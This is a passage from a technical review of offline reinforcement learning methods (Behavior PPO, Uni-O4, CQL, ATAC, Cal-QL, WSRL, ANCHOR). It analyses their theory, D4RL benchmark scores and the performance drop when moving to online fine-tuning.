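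The paper's formula starts the band at 0.5 to 1.5 on most datasets, but the released code uses 0.75 to 1.25. Either band limits only a single step. With the narrower one, ten accepted steps that each raise an action's probability by the full 25% would multiply it by 9.3. The method therefore shrinks the band by 4% per update for the first 200 updates, though this only lowers the ten-step figure to 6.7. In practice the policies moved much less. The plotted ratios to the imitated behaviour policy stayed within the original limits when the band shrank, but without the shrinking they sometimes went outside those limits and some runs crashed. Shrinking the band by 10% per update could also cause crashes.

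In *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, a new policy replaces the reference only if its return is higher, but the batch contains neither return. Lei, He and colleagues (2023) say in *Uni-O4* that the method obtains both by running the policies in the environment. Kun Lei is an author of both papers. The code released with *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* has a function named "offline_evaluate" that runs ten episodes in the simulator. Because a live test can reject a harmful step whatever the critic predicts, the method's scores are not evidence that small steps are safe without one. The scores are also little evidence of how the method would perform in settings such as medicine, where nobody could run such a test.

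The theory does not remove the need for the live test. The paper concludes that the batch can keep improving the policy, but it treats the distance between the latest policy and the behaviour policy as a constant, and smaller steps cannot make up for that distance. The printed bound also omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from a result by Achiam and colleagues, which makes the penalty 100 times too small at γ = 0.99. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that errors accumulate over the steps and give this as the reason for the live test.

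Uni-O4, the method Lei and colleagues propose, replaces live tests with an estimate. It simulates each policy in a model learned from the batch, adds up the critic's values along the simulated path and accepts the policy if the total rises. The estimate agreed with live tests about 80% of the time, or nearly 95% when Lei and colleagues allowed a 20% margin of error. At 80% accuracy, ten independent decisions in a row would all be right only about 11% of the time, though many of the mistakes were probably close calls, since agreement was so much higher with the margin.

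The table gives average D4RL scores. "One step" is Brandfonbrener and colleagues' method, and "Imitation" is the policy from which Behavior PPO starts.

| Datasets | Imitation | One step | IQL | Behavior PPO | Uni-O4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 61.7 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 83.4 | 90.7 |
| Robot hand (8) | 16.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Kitchen tasks (3) | 48.0 | 21.8 | 53.3 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
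| AntMaze (6) | 40.8 | 20.9 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 74.7 |

Uni-O4 did about as well as Behavior PPO without live tests during its policy updates. But it also starts from four imitated policies instead of one and uses IQL's critic, so the result does not show that its estimate is as good as a live test.

Two other comparisons in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* are more informative about repeated steps. Measuring each step from the latest policy gave consistently better results than measuring it from the imitated behaviour policy. However, updating the critic for each new policy gave worse results than keeping the behaviour policy's advantages throughout. So repeated improvement helped, at least with live tests, but repeated evaluation made results worse, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' explanation predicts.

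### Four chained policies

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* splits the policy update of TD3+BC into K smaller steps. TD3+BC trains one policy network, or actor, to maximize the critic's value while penalizing squared distance from the recorded actions. The looseness of this constraint is T, which is half of TD3+BC's α. The paper's method instead trains K actors in sequence, each with looseness T/K. The first is kept close to the recorded actions, and each later actor is kept close to the one before it. Only the last actor is deployed.

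Chaining improvement steps can lead to a policy that no single step reaches, even with a perfect, unchanging critic. Suppose an action has two coordinates and its value is −½(x² + 2y²). Starting from (1, 1), a single step of looseness h ends at (1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h)). Two steps with h = 1 end at (1/4, 1/9), whereas a single step reaches x = 1/4 only at h = 3, where y is 1/7. This example doesn't show that the additional endpoints available through chaining are better.

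The main experiment used nine D4RL locomotion datasets, four training runs per setting and 18 values of T from 0.05 to 40. An average score below 20 over the four runs counts as low.

| Actors | Mean, T up to 1.5 | Mean, T = 2.5 to 10 | Mean, T = 12 to 40 | Low scores, T = 2.5 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 | 53.7% |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 | 41.7% |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 | 35.2% |
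| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 | 25.0% |

The number of actors made little difference when the constraint was tight. As the constraint loosened, TD3+BC collapsed first. Much of the benefit of a longer chain came from avoiding collapse. About 65% of the gain from using four actors instead of three came from cases that rose from below 20 to at least 20.

The contrast may be less sharp in practice, because the researchers chose the ranges of T after seeing the results. The first range ends where TD3+BC did best, and the second ends where four actors were still within 10% of their peak. In a more practical check, they chose the best T for each method on two of the robots and tested it on the third. Four actors then averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8. Four actors scored 17.1 points higher on Hopper and 2.8 higher on Walker2d, but 8.9 lower on HalfCheetah.

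### What the moving reference contributes

The chain differs from TD3+BC in more than its moving reference, so the researchers ran a matched control with four actors and T at 4, 7 or 10. Each later actor stayed close to its predecessor in one version and to the first actor in the other. Moving the reference changed the score by −0.73 points on average, with a 95% interval from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect ranged from +24.9 on Hopper with data from a partly trained policy to −32.8 on HalfCheetah with expert data. In two HalfCheetah expert runs examined more closely, the second actor scored badly at the looser settings. Later actors recovered if they stayed close to the first actor, but got worse if each stayed close to its predecessor.

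This control is consistent with a moderate average effect in either direction, but it does not support the idea that moving the reference explains the chain's advantage. The critic is a more likely explanation. Only the first actor supplies the next actions for the critic's targets, so the later actors never affect the critic. In a chain of four, the first actor has looseness T/4, so it and the critic train exactly as they would in TD3+BC with a constraint four times as tight. At T = 10, for example, they train as in TD3+BC at 2.5, which is much closer than 10 to TD3+BC's best setting of 1.5.

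The scores fit this account. For T from 2.5 to 10, the first actor in the chain averaged 70.4 and the last 79.6, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC at the same values of T. The first actor achieved about three quarters of the gain over TD3+BC before any reference had moved. The remaining gain was 9.1 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 23.6. For T from 12 to 20, the first and last actors scored almost the same.

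The first actor's choices were closer to the recorded next actions than those of TD3+BC's actor at the same looseness T, while the last actor's choices were further from them than the first actor's, by a median of 36%. Replacing the recorded actions with the first actor's choices changed the critic's targets by a median of 38% less than the same replacement did in TD3+BC. A policy can therefore move further from the data while the critic's targets stay near it. According to the study, these distances do not show that the chain's critic is more accurate. A direct test would train TD3+BC's actor at T with a critic whose targets came from a separate actor at T/4.

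Experiments with IQL suggest that the critic is not the whole explanation. IQL's critic learns only from recorded actions, so the number of actors cannot affect it. When policies maximised the critic's value while imitating the data, longer chains still raised the average score at intermediate values of T, but not at the largest. With advantage-weighted imitation, the results varied by dataset. On Hopper and HalfCheetah with expert data, a single actor at T = 1.5 kept a high return, while the returns of the last actors in longer chains collapsed.

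## Pessimistic value estimates: conservative Q-learning

Pessimistic methods lower the critic's values for actions the dataset covers poorly, usually without a separate limit on how far the policy moves from the baseline. The best-known is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

### How CQL changes the critic

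A critic normally learns by reducing the squared difference between Q(s, a) and its training target for each recorded action. CQL adds a penalty, so that the critic minimises the average over the records of

α·[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½(Q(s, a) − target)²,

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over all possible actions a′. The logarithm of the sum behaves like a smooth maximum, so reducing it pushes down the highest values in the state, whether or not the data contains those actions. The term −Q(s, a) pushes the recorded actions back up. A larger α means more pessimism.

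Suppose a state has three actions. A makes up 90% of the records and is worth 0.50, B makes up 10% and is worth 0.80, and C never appears and is worth 0.40. The critic's targets for A and B are right, but it extrapolates a value of 0.90 for C. When the critic's values are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, the penalty pushes A up with a strength of 0.64α and pushes B and C down with strengths of 0.25α and 0.39α. Training on the records of A and B pulls their values back towards the targets. C's value keeps falling because it has no records to counter the penalty.

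For a recorded action, the two forces balance at

Q(a) = target − α·(p(a)/b(a) − 1),

where b(a) is the action's share of the records and p(a) is its share of the total of exp Q. The table gives the values that A and B approach.

| α | A | B | C | Preferred action | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | C | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.59 | keeps falling | B | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | keeps falling | A | 0.50 |
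| 1 | 0.65 | −0.54 | keeps falling | A | 0.50 |

A small penalty removes the false value of C and leaves B with the highest value. Once α passes about 0.07, B's value drops below A's, even though the critic's target for B was right. At very large α, the values of A and B reflect only how often each action appears.

The penalty depends on an action's share of the records, so B gets the same penalty whether its 10% consists of two records or 100,000. Kumar and colleagues show that the α their theory requires shrinks as the data grows, but a single α applies to every state, including those with few records.

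### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove two results about underestimation. If the penalty only lowers values, a large enough α keeps the estimate for every action in every recorded state below its true value, with high probability. For full CQL, which also raises the values of recorded actions, the theorem covers only the average value of the policy's actions in each recorded state.

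The row for α = 0.1 shows the difference. A policy that chooses in proportion to exp Q takes A 53% of the time and B 47%. The critic's estimate of this policy's value is 0.49, below the true value of 0.64, so the bound holds. But its estimate for A is 0.54, above the true value of 0.50.

Apart from sampling error, the underestimate in a single state is α times

Σ π(a|s)·(π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1),

which *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies. It is zero when the learned policy equals the behaviour policy. Sampling error remains in that case, so no α can guarantee a lower bound there. The divergence also rises steeply for rare actions. Always taking an action that has 10% of the records costs 9, and with 1% of the records it costs 99, while the KL divergences are only 2.3 and 4.6.

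Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL in effect maximises the return in a model built from the data, minus a penalty proportional to this divergence. CQL is therefore also a proximity constraint, although it does not restrict the policy directly.

The theorems assume that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, so they don't cover action C. They apply to critics that store each value separately and extend to linear critics and some neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. A lower bound is also no evidence that the critic ranks actions correctly, since a critic that valued every action at minus a million would give one too.

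Another theorem bounds how much worse CQL's policy can be than the behaviour policy. The bound is a sampling-error term minus the policy's gain in the model. With γ = 0.99, rewards of size at most 1, four actions, 10,000 records in every state and a divergence of 1, the error term is about 570, even with both of the theorem's statistical constants set to 1. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so neither a gain nor a loss can exceed 200. Even with the largest possible gain, the theorem therefore allows a loss of about 370, which is more than the policy could actually lose.

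In practice, CQL's critic did underestimate its policies' values, by 7 to 43 on three Hopper datasets. The version that only pushes values down underestimated them by 23 to 157. BEAR overestimated its policies' values by 4 to about 1,400, and taking the lowest of 20 critics' estimates gave values too high by 2,470 to 885,000.

CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on D4RL data from a single policy. On mixtures of random and expert data, it scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 91.1 on Walker2d and 110.5 on Hopper, while the best of the other methods reached 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. Some of the CQL paper's other comparisons are doubtful because the same five scores appear for the earlier methods on two different Walker2d datasets.

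*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* varied the share of random data in the Walker2d and HalfCheetah mixtures and found that CQL did worse as that share rose. The chi-squared penalty would produce this pattern, because it penalizes expert actions more as they become rarer.

### Why subtracting a confidence width helps

The general theory of pessimism uses a penalty that does depend on the number of records. Suppose that each policy's estimated return Ĵ(π) is within a width w(π) of its true return. A pessimistic learner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ − w. For any other policy π,

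J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − w(π) ≥ J(π) − 2w(π).

The first and last steps use the width, and the middle step holds because the learner chose π̂ over π. The only width left in the final bound is that of π, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. A learner that maximises Ĵ instead can fall short of π by as much as w(π) + w(π̂), and it tends to choose a policy with a large width.

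Over many steps, the width of a policy is the discounted sum of the widths along its path. Jin, Yang and Wang, and separately Rashidinejad and colleagues, proved guarantees of this kind in 2021. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual condition for competing with the best policy, which is that the data must cover that policy but need not cover any other. Every state-action pair the best policy visits must appear in the data, and its share of the data must not be vanishingly small compared with its share of that policy's visits.

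In the earlier example with one action tried 900 times and ten tried once each, subtracting three standard errors lowers the familiar action's estimate by 0.03 and each rare action's estimate by 0.90. The familiar action's lowered estimate then averages 0.47, while the highest of the ten rare actions' lowered estimates averages −0.04. The pessimistic learner chooses a rare action in about 0.6% of repetitions, compared with about 99% for the unprotected learner. But it would also usually reject a rare action whose true value was 1.0.

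### Pessimism and the worst case

Xiao and colleagues replied in 2021 that pessimism is not the only minimax-optimal rule. A rule is minimax-optimal if no other has a smaller worst-case loss, usually ignoring constant factors. For a single state with finitely many actions, they showed that rules that add a confidence width to each action's estimated value, subtract it or use the estimate alone are all minimax-optimal.

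Opposite rules can be equally good in the worst case, as this example shows. Suppose one action is known to be worth 0.50 and another has a single recorded reward with a noise of 0.3. The learner lowers that reward by 0.3, raises it by 0.3 or leaves it unchanged, and picks the second action if the result exceeds 0.50. For each rule, the table gives the largest average loss over all true values of the second action.

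| Rule | If the familiar action is better | If the rare action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.010 | 0.152 |
| No adjustment | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Optimistic | 0.152 | 0.010 |

Pessimism and optimism have the same worst case but lose in different situations, and making no adjustment does better than either. When the familiar action is the baseline's choice, the pessimistic rule loses at most 0.010 against the baseline on average, while the optimistic rule loses up to fifteen times as much. Pessimism therefore suits a user who mainly wants to avoid falling below the baseline. Xiao and colleagues justified pessimism by a different criterion, which weights the loss by how hard it is to predict the best achievable value from the data.

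### Measuring pessimism from the behaviour policy

ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic), which Cheng and colleagues published in 2022, applies pessimism to the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy. The performance difference lemma also holds with the two policies exchanged:

J(π) − J(π_b) = E[Q^π(s, π) − Q^π(s, a)]/(1 − γ).

Here the average runs over the behaviour policy's states and actions, which the batch contains. Q^π is the new policy's true Q-function, and Q^π(s, π) is its average over the new policy's actions. The batch does not reveal Q^π, so ATAC trains a critic f to make the difference as unfavourable as the records allow. The policy maximises

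the minimum over f of {E[f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + β·(error of f on the records)}.

When the policy copies the behaviour policy, the first term is zero for every critic, so the best policy's score is at least zero. The best policy's true Q-function is one of the critics and has no error, so the first term is at least zero for that critic. The best policy is therefore at least as good as the behaviour policy for any β, whereas CQL's guarantee depends on α.

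This argument requires an exact measure of the critic's error, a set of critics that contains the true one, and a policy that reaches the maximum. Cheng and colleagues claim improvement across a wide range of settings, but not all, with finite data and neural networks. However, Li and colleagues found that ATAC did worse than plain imitation on some robot-arm tasks, including opening a drawer and closing a box, even with the correct reward. They suggest overfitting or optimisation errors as the cause. Their tests used goals absent from the training data, which the guarantee does not cover.

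### Performance that peaks and declines

The 2020 paper that introduced CQL listed the lack of a good early-stopping rule as an open problem. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) showed why such a rule matters on a real WidowX robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it in a tray. The data were 200 trajectories from a noisy scripted policy that succeeded 35% of the time. The table gives successes in nine trials. The second row adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail about the state the critic's internal representation can carry.

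| Method | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CQL with bottleneck | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

After 200 epochs, plain CQL succeeded in 22% of trials, below the 35% of the policy that collected the data. With only nine trials per policy, the fall from seven successes to two is suggestive but not conclusive, because a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

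In the proposed explanation, the penalty keeps lowering the highest values outside the data. Those values enter the training targets, so the estimates for recorded actions eventually fall too. The recorded actions still have the highest values in their states, so the policy moves back towards imitating them. Imitation performs poorly when most of the recorded attempts failed.

This suggests a stopping rule that needs no live trials. The user tracks the critic's average value for recorded actions and keeps the last policy saved when that average peaks. The next saved policy may be better if the policy trains more slowly than the critic. On the WidowX, the rule gave epoch 50, just after the peak. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues varied the dataset size from 50 to 10,000 trajectories. On the smaller datasets, the average value rose and then fell, and policies saved near the peak performed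 nearly as well as the best policy from the run.

Wu and colleagues had found that Q-values worked poorly for choosing between settings. The stopping rule uses them for an easier task, comparing policies from a single run, and relies on a pattern that CQL's penalty produces.

CQL can also fail because the network is too weak to fit its objective. In simulation with ten or more kinds of object, the critic's one-step errors were between 1 and 2. Over a 30-step task, these could add up to 30–60, although the true values of two policies could differ by at most 30. On two tasks with a Sawyer robot, placing a lid on a pot and opening a drawer, plain CQL failed in all 24 trials. The critic's value did not decline, but its training errors stayed large. With a larger policy network, CQL succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on the first task and 8 of 12 on the second.

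A falling value can also mean that α is too high. Kumar and colleagues advise users to try the bottleneck or a similar measure first, and to lower α only if the value keeps falling. If a larger network cannot reduce the penalty term, they advise raising α. The default of 1.0 worked in all their main experiments, so those experiments provide little evidence of how well the advice on α works.

### When more pessimism stops helping

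In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied α on Cube Double, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves cubes. They trained CQL for a million updates at each setting, then measured the success rate and the share of the policy's actions that fell outside a region holding 95% of an imitation policy's actions.

Raising α at first reduced the share of outside actions and increased success. The share was lowest at α = 2, but success peaked at α = 10. Above α = 10, success fell and the share no longer declined steadily. A user who chose α by how close the policy stayed to the data, which can be measured without live trials, would therefore have set it too low.

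Lin and colleagues argue that the later fall occurs because a strong penalty lowers values broadly, so the critic no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. They did not measure how well the critic ranked actions. The three-action state suggests that the critic may instead give the actions clearly different values but rank them by how common they are. Comparing the critic's ranking with simulated returns would distinguish the two explanations. The evidence also comes from one task, and the closeness measure uses only a two-dimensional projection of the actions.

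To remedy this, they stop training the policy on the critic. They instead sample N actions from an imitation policy and use the critic to choose among them, much as in BCQ without its adjustment network. Over 30 tasks, this raised the average success rate of an IQL-based method from 47.9% to 68.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Lin and colleagues chose N separately for each task using the measured results.

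Choosing N involves the same trade-off. More proposals give the critic better actions to choose from, but also more actions whose values it overestimates. On Cube Double, the success rate with IQL's critic was 5% at N = 1, 77% at N = 4 and 62% at N = 32.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained five batch methods on data in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. On some datasets, the resulting policies outperformed both the behaviour policy and plain imitation, and a few outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

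They call the cause a "survival instinct". A pessimistic learner gives low values to anything outside the data, so it prefers actions that keep it inside the data for as long as possible. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the learner values leaving the data at −200. If all rewards are zero, leaving after 100 steps is worth −73, leaving after 500 steps is worth −1.3, and staying forever is worth 0. Staying is still better if every step inside the data earns −1, because staying forever is then worth −100 and leaving after ten steps is worth −190.

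Staying inside the data helps only if the data is weighted towards good behaviour. In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, so long trajectories usually come from robots that move well. A policy that stays inside such data has to avoid falling. The true reward in Hopper also includes a bonus for every step without a fall, so staying upright earns a substantial part of the score.

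The table gives average episode lengths, out of a maximum of 1,000 steps, after training on data from partly trained policies. The behaviour policy averaged 457 steps on Hopper and 840 on Walker2d. PSPI is another pessimistic method, whose critic lowers the policy's value itself rather than its advantage over the data. The "falls removed" column gives results for training on the true reward without the transitions in which the robot falls. Li and colleagues also removed these transitions in all the wrong-reward runs.

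| Task and method | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, PSPI | 907 | 834 | 898 | 993 | 908 |
| Hopper, IQL | 571 | 446 | 539 | 595 | 631 |
| Hopper, CQL | 851 | 504 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Walker2d, ATAC | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d, PSPI | 989 | 992 | 998 | 1,000 | 973 |
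| Walker2d, IQL | 930 | 517 | 831 | 977 | 739 |
| Walker2d, CQL | 991 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

ATAC and PSPI kept the robots upright with any reward. CQL's failure on Walker2d seems to come from removing the falls from the data rather than from the wrong rewards. When CQL was trained with the true reward but without the falls (third column), it lasted only 130 steps, about as long as with zero or random rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that its training became unstable without the signals that mark the end of an episode.

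Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose settings for the wrong-reward policies. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings, ran the policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. Choosing among so few settings cannot explain results as consistent as ATAC's, but it can inflate individual scores. In one case, PSPI's chosen setting scored 101.1 over the two tuning runs and 58.8 over ten new ones.

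The effect weakened on Hopper and Walker2d when the data came from many different policies. Such data offers more ways to survive without performing well. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't indicate how well a policy performs. With wrong rewards, the methods mostly did no better on HalfCheetah than the behaviour policy or imitation. On the HalfCheetah mixture of partly trained and expert data, scores fell as the rewards became more misleading.

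Two of the three robots in the usual D4RL locomotion average are Hopper and Walker2d, where a pessimistic method can score well by staying inside the data. A high average therefore shows that the policy works on those tasks, but not that the method learned from the rewards. A lead over another method doesn't show this either, since the higher-scoring method may simply be better at survival.

Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards, as a control. They measure the help that the data gives by

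J*/(J* − J_wrong),

where J* is the best possible return and J_wrong is the lowest of the three wrong-reward returns. With J* = 100, a J_wrong of 90 gives 10 and a J_wrong of 50 gives 2. If J_wrong reaches J*, the measure is infinite, as it was for ATAC on expert data from Hopper and Walker2d. A benchmark on which this number is high cannot separate methods by how well they use rewards.

The same theory predicts that a pessimistic learner will stay safe if the data contains only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every transition with a safety cost from 16 datasets and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The policies usually had low costs, except on tasks that involve moving in circles. On two of those, ATAC's costs were 2.79 and 4.45, compared with 0.69 and 1.05 for the best specialised method.

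Data can also favour the wrong behaviour, and then even a correct reward may not help. Which behaviour the data favours can depend on how the recorded episodes end. In the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked success as a final state, so successful attempts ended early while failed ones ran for the full 500 steps. The learner treats a final state as lasting forever, and it did well on several tasks even with wrong rewards. Without that mark, all attempts would have run for 500 steps, and staying inside the data would not have favoured success.

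## Moving from batch training to live training

Performance often falls sharply when a batch-trained policy starts to learn from its own experience, even though real rewards can now correct the critic. Recovery can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Researchers have attributed the drop to a critic that was not trained on the states and actions it now has to evaluate, pessimistic value estimates on the wrong scale, and the loss of the old batch data.

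### A good policy with a new critic

In *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus isolated the critic's role in the drop in return. They trained TD3 agents on four simulated robots, stopped training before the agents reached their best performance, and copied only the policy into a new agent. They kept the policy fixed for 50,000 steps while the new agent's critic learned from the resulting data. When policy updates began, the return usually collapsed and took about 500,000 steps to recover.

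The fall was smaller if the new agent also received the old agent's critic or records. To find out what the new critic lacked, Wexler and colleagues compared the value it gave the policy's action with the values it gave random variations of that action. For a HalfCheetah policy with a return of about 10,000, the policy's action ranked at the 52nd percentile on average under the new critic and at the 95th under the original. The original critic had trained on many worse actions, but the new one had trained on little except the policy's own. The new critic therefore rated about half of the nearby actions higher than the policy's, and the first updates moved the policy towards them.

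Live rewards were slow to correct the extrapolation error of batch training because the first updates were large enough to take the robot into unfamiliar states. The critic's values for those states were still close to their random starting values, so it could not reliably guide the robot back to familiar states.

Stronger policies tended to fall further. Wexler and colleagues suggest that higher returns make the critic's slopes steeper, which makes the updates larger. The average slope was indeed about 0.08 for the policy with a return of 10,000 and 0.04 for one with 4,000. Their proof is weaker evidence than this measurement, because it assumes that the values of all actions grow in the same proportion, and the records contain no data on untried actions. A workshop version by Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus, *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*,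 shows that scaling down the updates reduces the fall for both policies but slows improvement.

Their remedy, confidence constrained learning, gives weight α to the critic and 1 − α to imitating the starting policy. It raises α as the percentile of the chosen actions rises. If α starts at 0.01 at the 50th percentile, it reaches 0.1 at the 75th and 1 at the 100th. The method also removes any part of the imitation update that would lower the critic's value.

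When training started from the HalfCheetah policy with a return of 10,000, the method's lowest return was 7,393 and its highest was 10,875, compared with −1,084 and 11,381 for unconstrained TD3. When training started from the policy with a return of 4,000, the lowest was 2,690 and the highest was 8,521, compared with −589 and 9,626. The two cases used starting values of α that differed by a factor of 100, so the method needs tuning. The percentile also comes from the critic, so if the policy moves to an action that the critic overrates, the percentile there is high and the constraint loosens.

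### Values on the wrong scale

Keeping the old critic creates a different problem if it was trained pessimistically. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, tracked CQL, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data, as it moved from batch to live training on a robot task of picking up and placing objects. Its normalised return fell from about 0.5 and recovered only as the critic's values rose to the scale of the true returns. TD3+BC and IQL improved slowly on the same task.

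Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 0.8, but the critic values it at −2 and every other action lower still. The critic ranks the actions correctly. In live training, the policy tries another action that is worth 0.3, and training raises the critic's estimate for that action towards 0.3. Once the estimate passes −2, the policy moves to this worse action until the critic has also corrected its estimate for the usual one.

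Cal-QL requires the critic's average value for the learned policy to be at least the true value of a reference policy in every recorded state. The reference is usually the behaviour policy, whose value V_ref(s) the learner can estimate directly from recorded returns. In the part of CQL's penalty that pushes values down, Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) with

max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)).

Once an estimate falls below the reference value, the penalty stops lowering it. If the behaviour policy is worth 0.5 in the example, the usual action's estimate stays near 0.5, and the action worth 0.3 no longer looks better. An action worth 0.6 still looks better, although the usual action is really worth 0.8. Calibration therefore limits how far the policy's performance should fall, but does not rule out a drop. Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL beat earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks in live training that mixed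 old and new data.

### Discarding the old data

Training on a large old dataset is slow, so Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested what happens when live training leaves it out. On a task where a robot arm operates kitchen appliances, the success rates of IQL and CQL fell almost to zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate fell and recovered, but struggled to get beyond its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call a temporary fall "unlearning" and a loss that later training can hardly repair "forgetting".

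They then varied the share of old data in each training batch from 0 to 25%. With less old data, the critic's errors on old data grew, while its errors on new data stayed small. A user who monitors only the live training error would therefore miss the growing errors on old data.

Zhou and colleagues also found that values on the new records fell at first, which they call a "downward spiral". Batch training has usually given unfamiliar states and actions low values, and the targets for live transitions now use those values. If the reward is 0 and the next value is −2, the target at γ = 0.99 is −1.98, even if the true value is 0.8. The low target then lowers estimates for earlier states. If CQL's penalty is still active, it lowers the values of untried actions further.

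Their remedy, WSRL, runs the batch-trained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps to collect data. It then switches to an ordinary online method with ten critics, four updates per live step and no pessimism. From the new data, the critic learns how much reward the policy gets in the states it actually visits. Wexler and colleagues had collected ten times as many steps before the first policy update and still saw a collapse, but their critic started untrained, and a warm-up of good actions cannot teach an untrained critic which actions are bad.

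### What did not prevent the fall

In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on robot-control tasks with 400,000 live steps. They measured failure as the drop from the starting success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

In the main comparisons, removing the old data from CQL's live training often caused a sharp early fall in performance. Without the old data, dropping CQL's penalty gave equal or better final success on all four tasks tested. An additional experiment on four tasks qualifies the case for keeping the old data. The table gives averages over five runs per task.

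| Used in live training | Early fall | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Old data and CQL's penalty | 40 points | 75% |
| Old data only | 50 points | 85% |
| Neither | 51 points | 67% |

Without the penalty, keeping old data barely changed the early drop in performance but raised final success. Zhou and colleagues found that an online method trained from scratch, with old data in its replay buffer, learned faster than Cal-QL starting from a trained policy. Both results suggest that pessimistic updates hold back later learning more than old data does.

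Longer warm-ups and more critic updates per live step did not reliably prevent collapse. Changing the batch size, learning rates, network size or length of batch training did not reliably prevent it either. Changing the strength of the Cal-QL penalty helped in two mazes but not consistently elsewhere.

Cho and colleagues also penalised the critic for drifting from its batch-trained version. They converted both critics' values into action probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions more probability, and measured the drift as the KL divergence between the two distributions. The critic drifted more slowly, but the policy still collapsed. This is evidence against the idea that a fast change in the ranking of actions fully explains the collapse. It is weaker evidence against the downward spiral, because lowering every value in a state by the same amount leaves the softmax unchanged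 and so isn't penalised.

### A constraint that fades

ANCHOR puts the constraint on the policy instead. The policy maximises the average over live states of

Q(s, a) − βₜ·KL(π, π_off),

where π_off is the frozen batch-trained policy. Language-model training uses a similar penalty. The weight βₜ falls in a straight line from β₀ to zero over T steps and then stays at zero. ANCHOR also cuts CQL's penalty to a small remainder, which was zero on four of the six main tasks and a fifth of its earlier strength on the two kitchen tasks.

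Suppose π_off takes action A with probability 90% and B with 10%, and the critic wrongly values B at 0.5 above A. The best policy reweights π_off by exp(Q(s, a)/βₜ), as in advantage-weighted imitation. At βₜ = 1 it takes B only 15% of the time, still often enough to collect evidence about B. If β₀ = 1 and T = 160,000, B does not become the likelier action until about step 124,000, which leaves time for that evidence to correct the critic's error.

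In the main experiment, no method used old data during live training. The tasks were navigating two large mazes, doing two sets of kitchen jobs, and using a robot hand to open a door or turn a pen. Each table cell gives the starting success rate, its largest fall in the first 100,000 steps, and its value at 400,000 steps, all in percentage points.

| Task | ANCHOR | WSRL | Cal-QL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
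| Maze, "diverse" data | 33 / 10 / 97 | 24 / 7 / 68 | 26 / 17 / 97 | 26 / 21 / 92 |
| Maze, "play" data | 29 / 11 / 96 | 29 / 20 / 95 | 24 / 16 / 90 | 28 / 16 / 95 |
| Kitchen, "partial" data | 70 / 6 / 100 | 73 / 68 / 93 | 68 / 68 / 70 | 70 / 70 / 44 |
| Kitchen, "mixed" data | 47 / 3 / 81 | 47 / 42 / 72 | 52 / 52 / 45 | 58 / 58 / 40 |
| Door | 26 / 26 / 100 | 31 / 31 / 80 | 21 / 21 / 19 | 8 / 8 / 18 |
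| Pen | 69 / 14 / 100 | 66 / 52 / 97 | 75 / 33 / 94 | 58 / 58 / 81 |
| Average | 46 / 12 / 96 | 45 / 37 / 84 | 44 / 35 / 69 | 41 / 39 / 62 |

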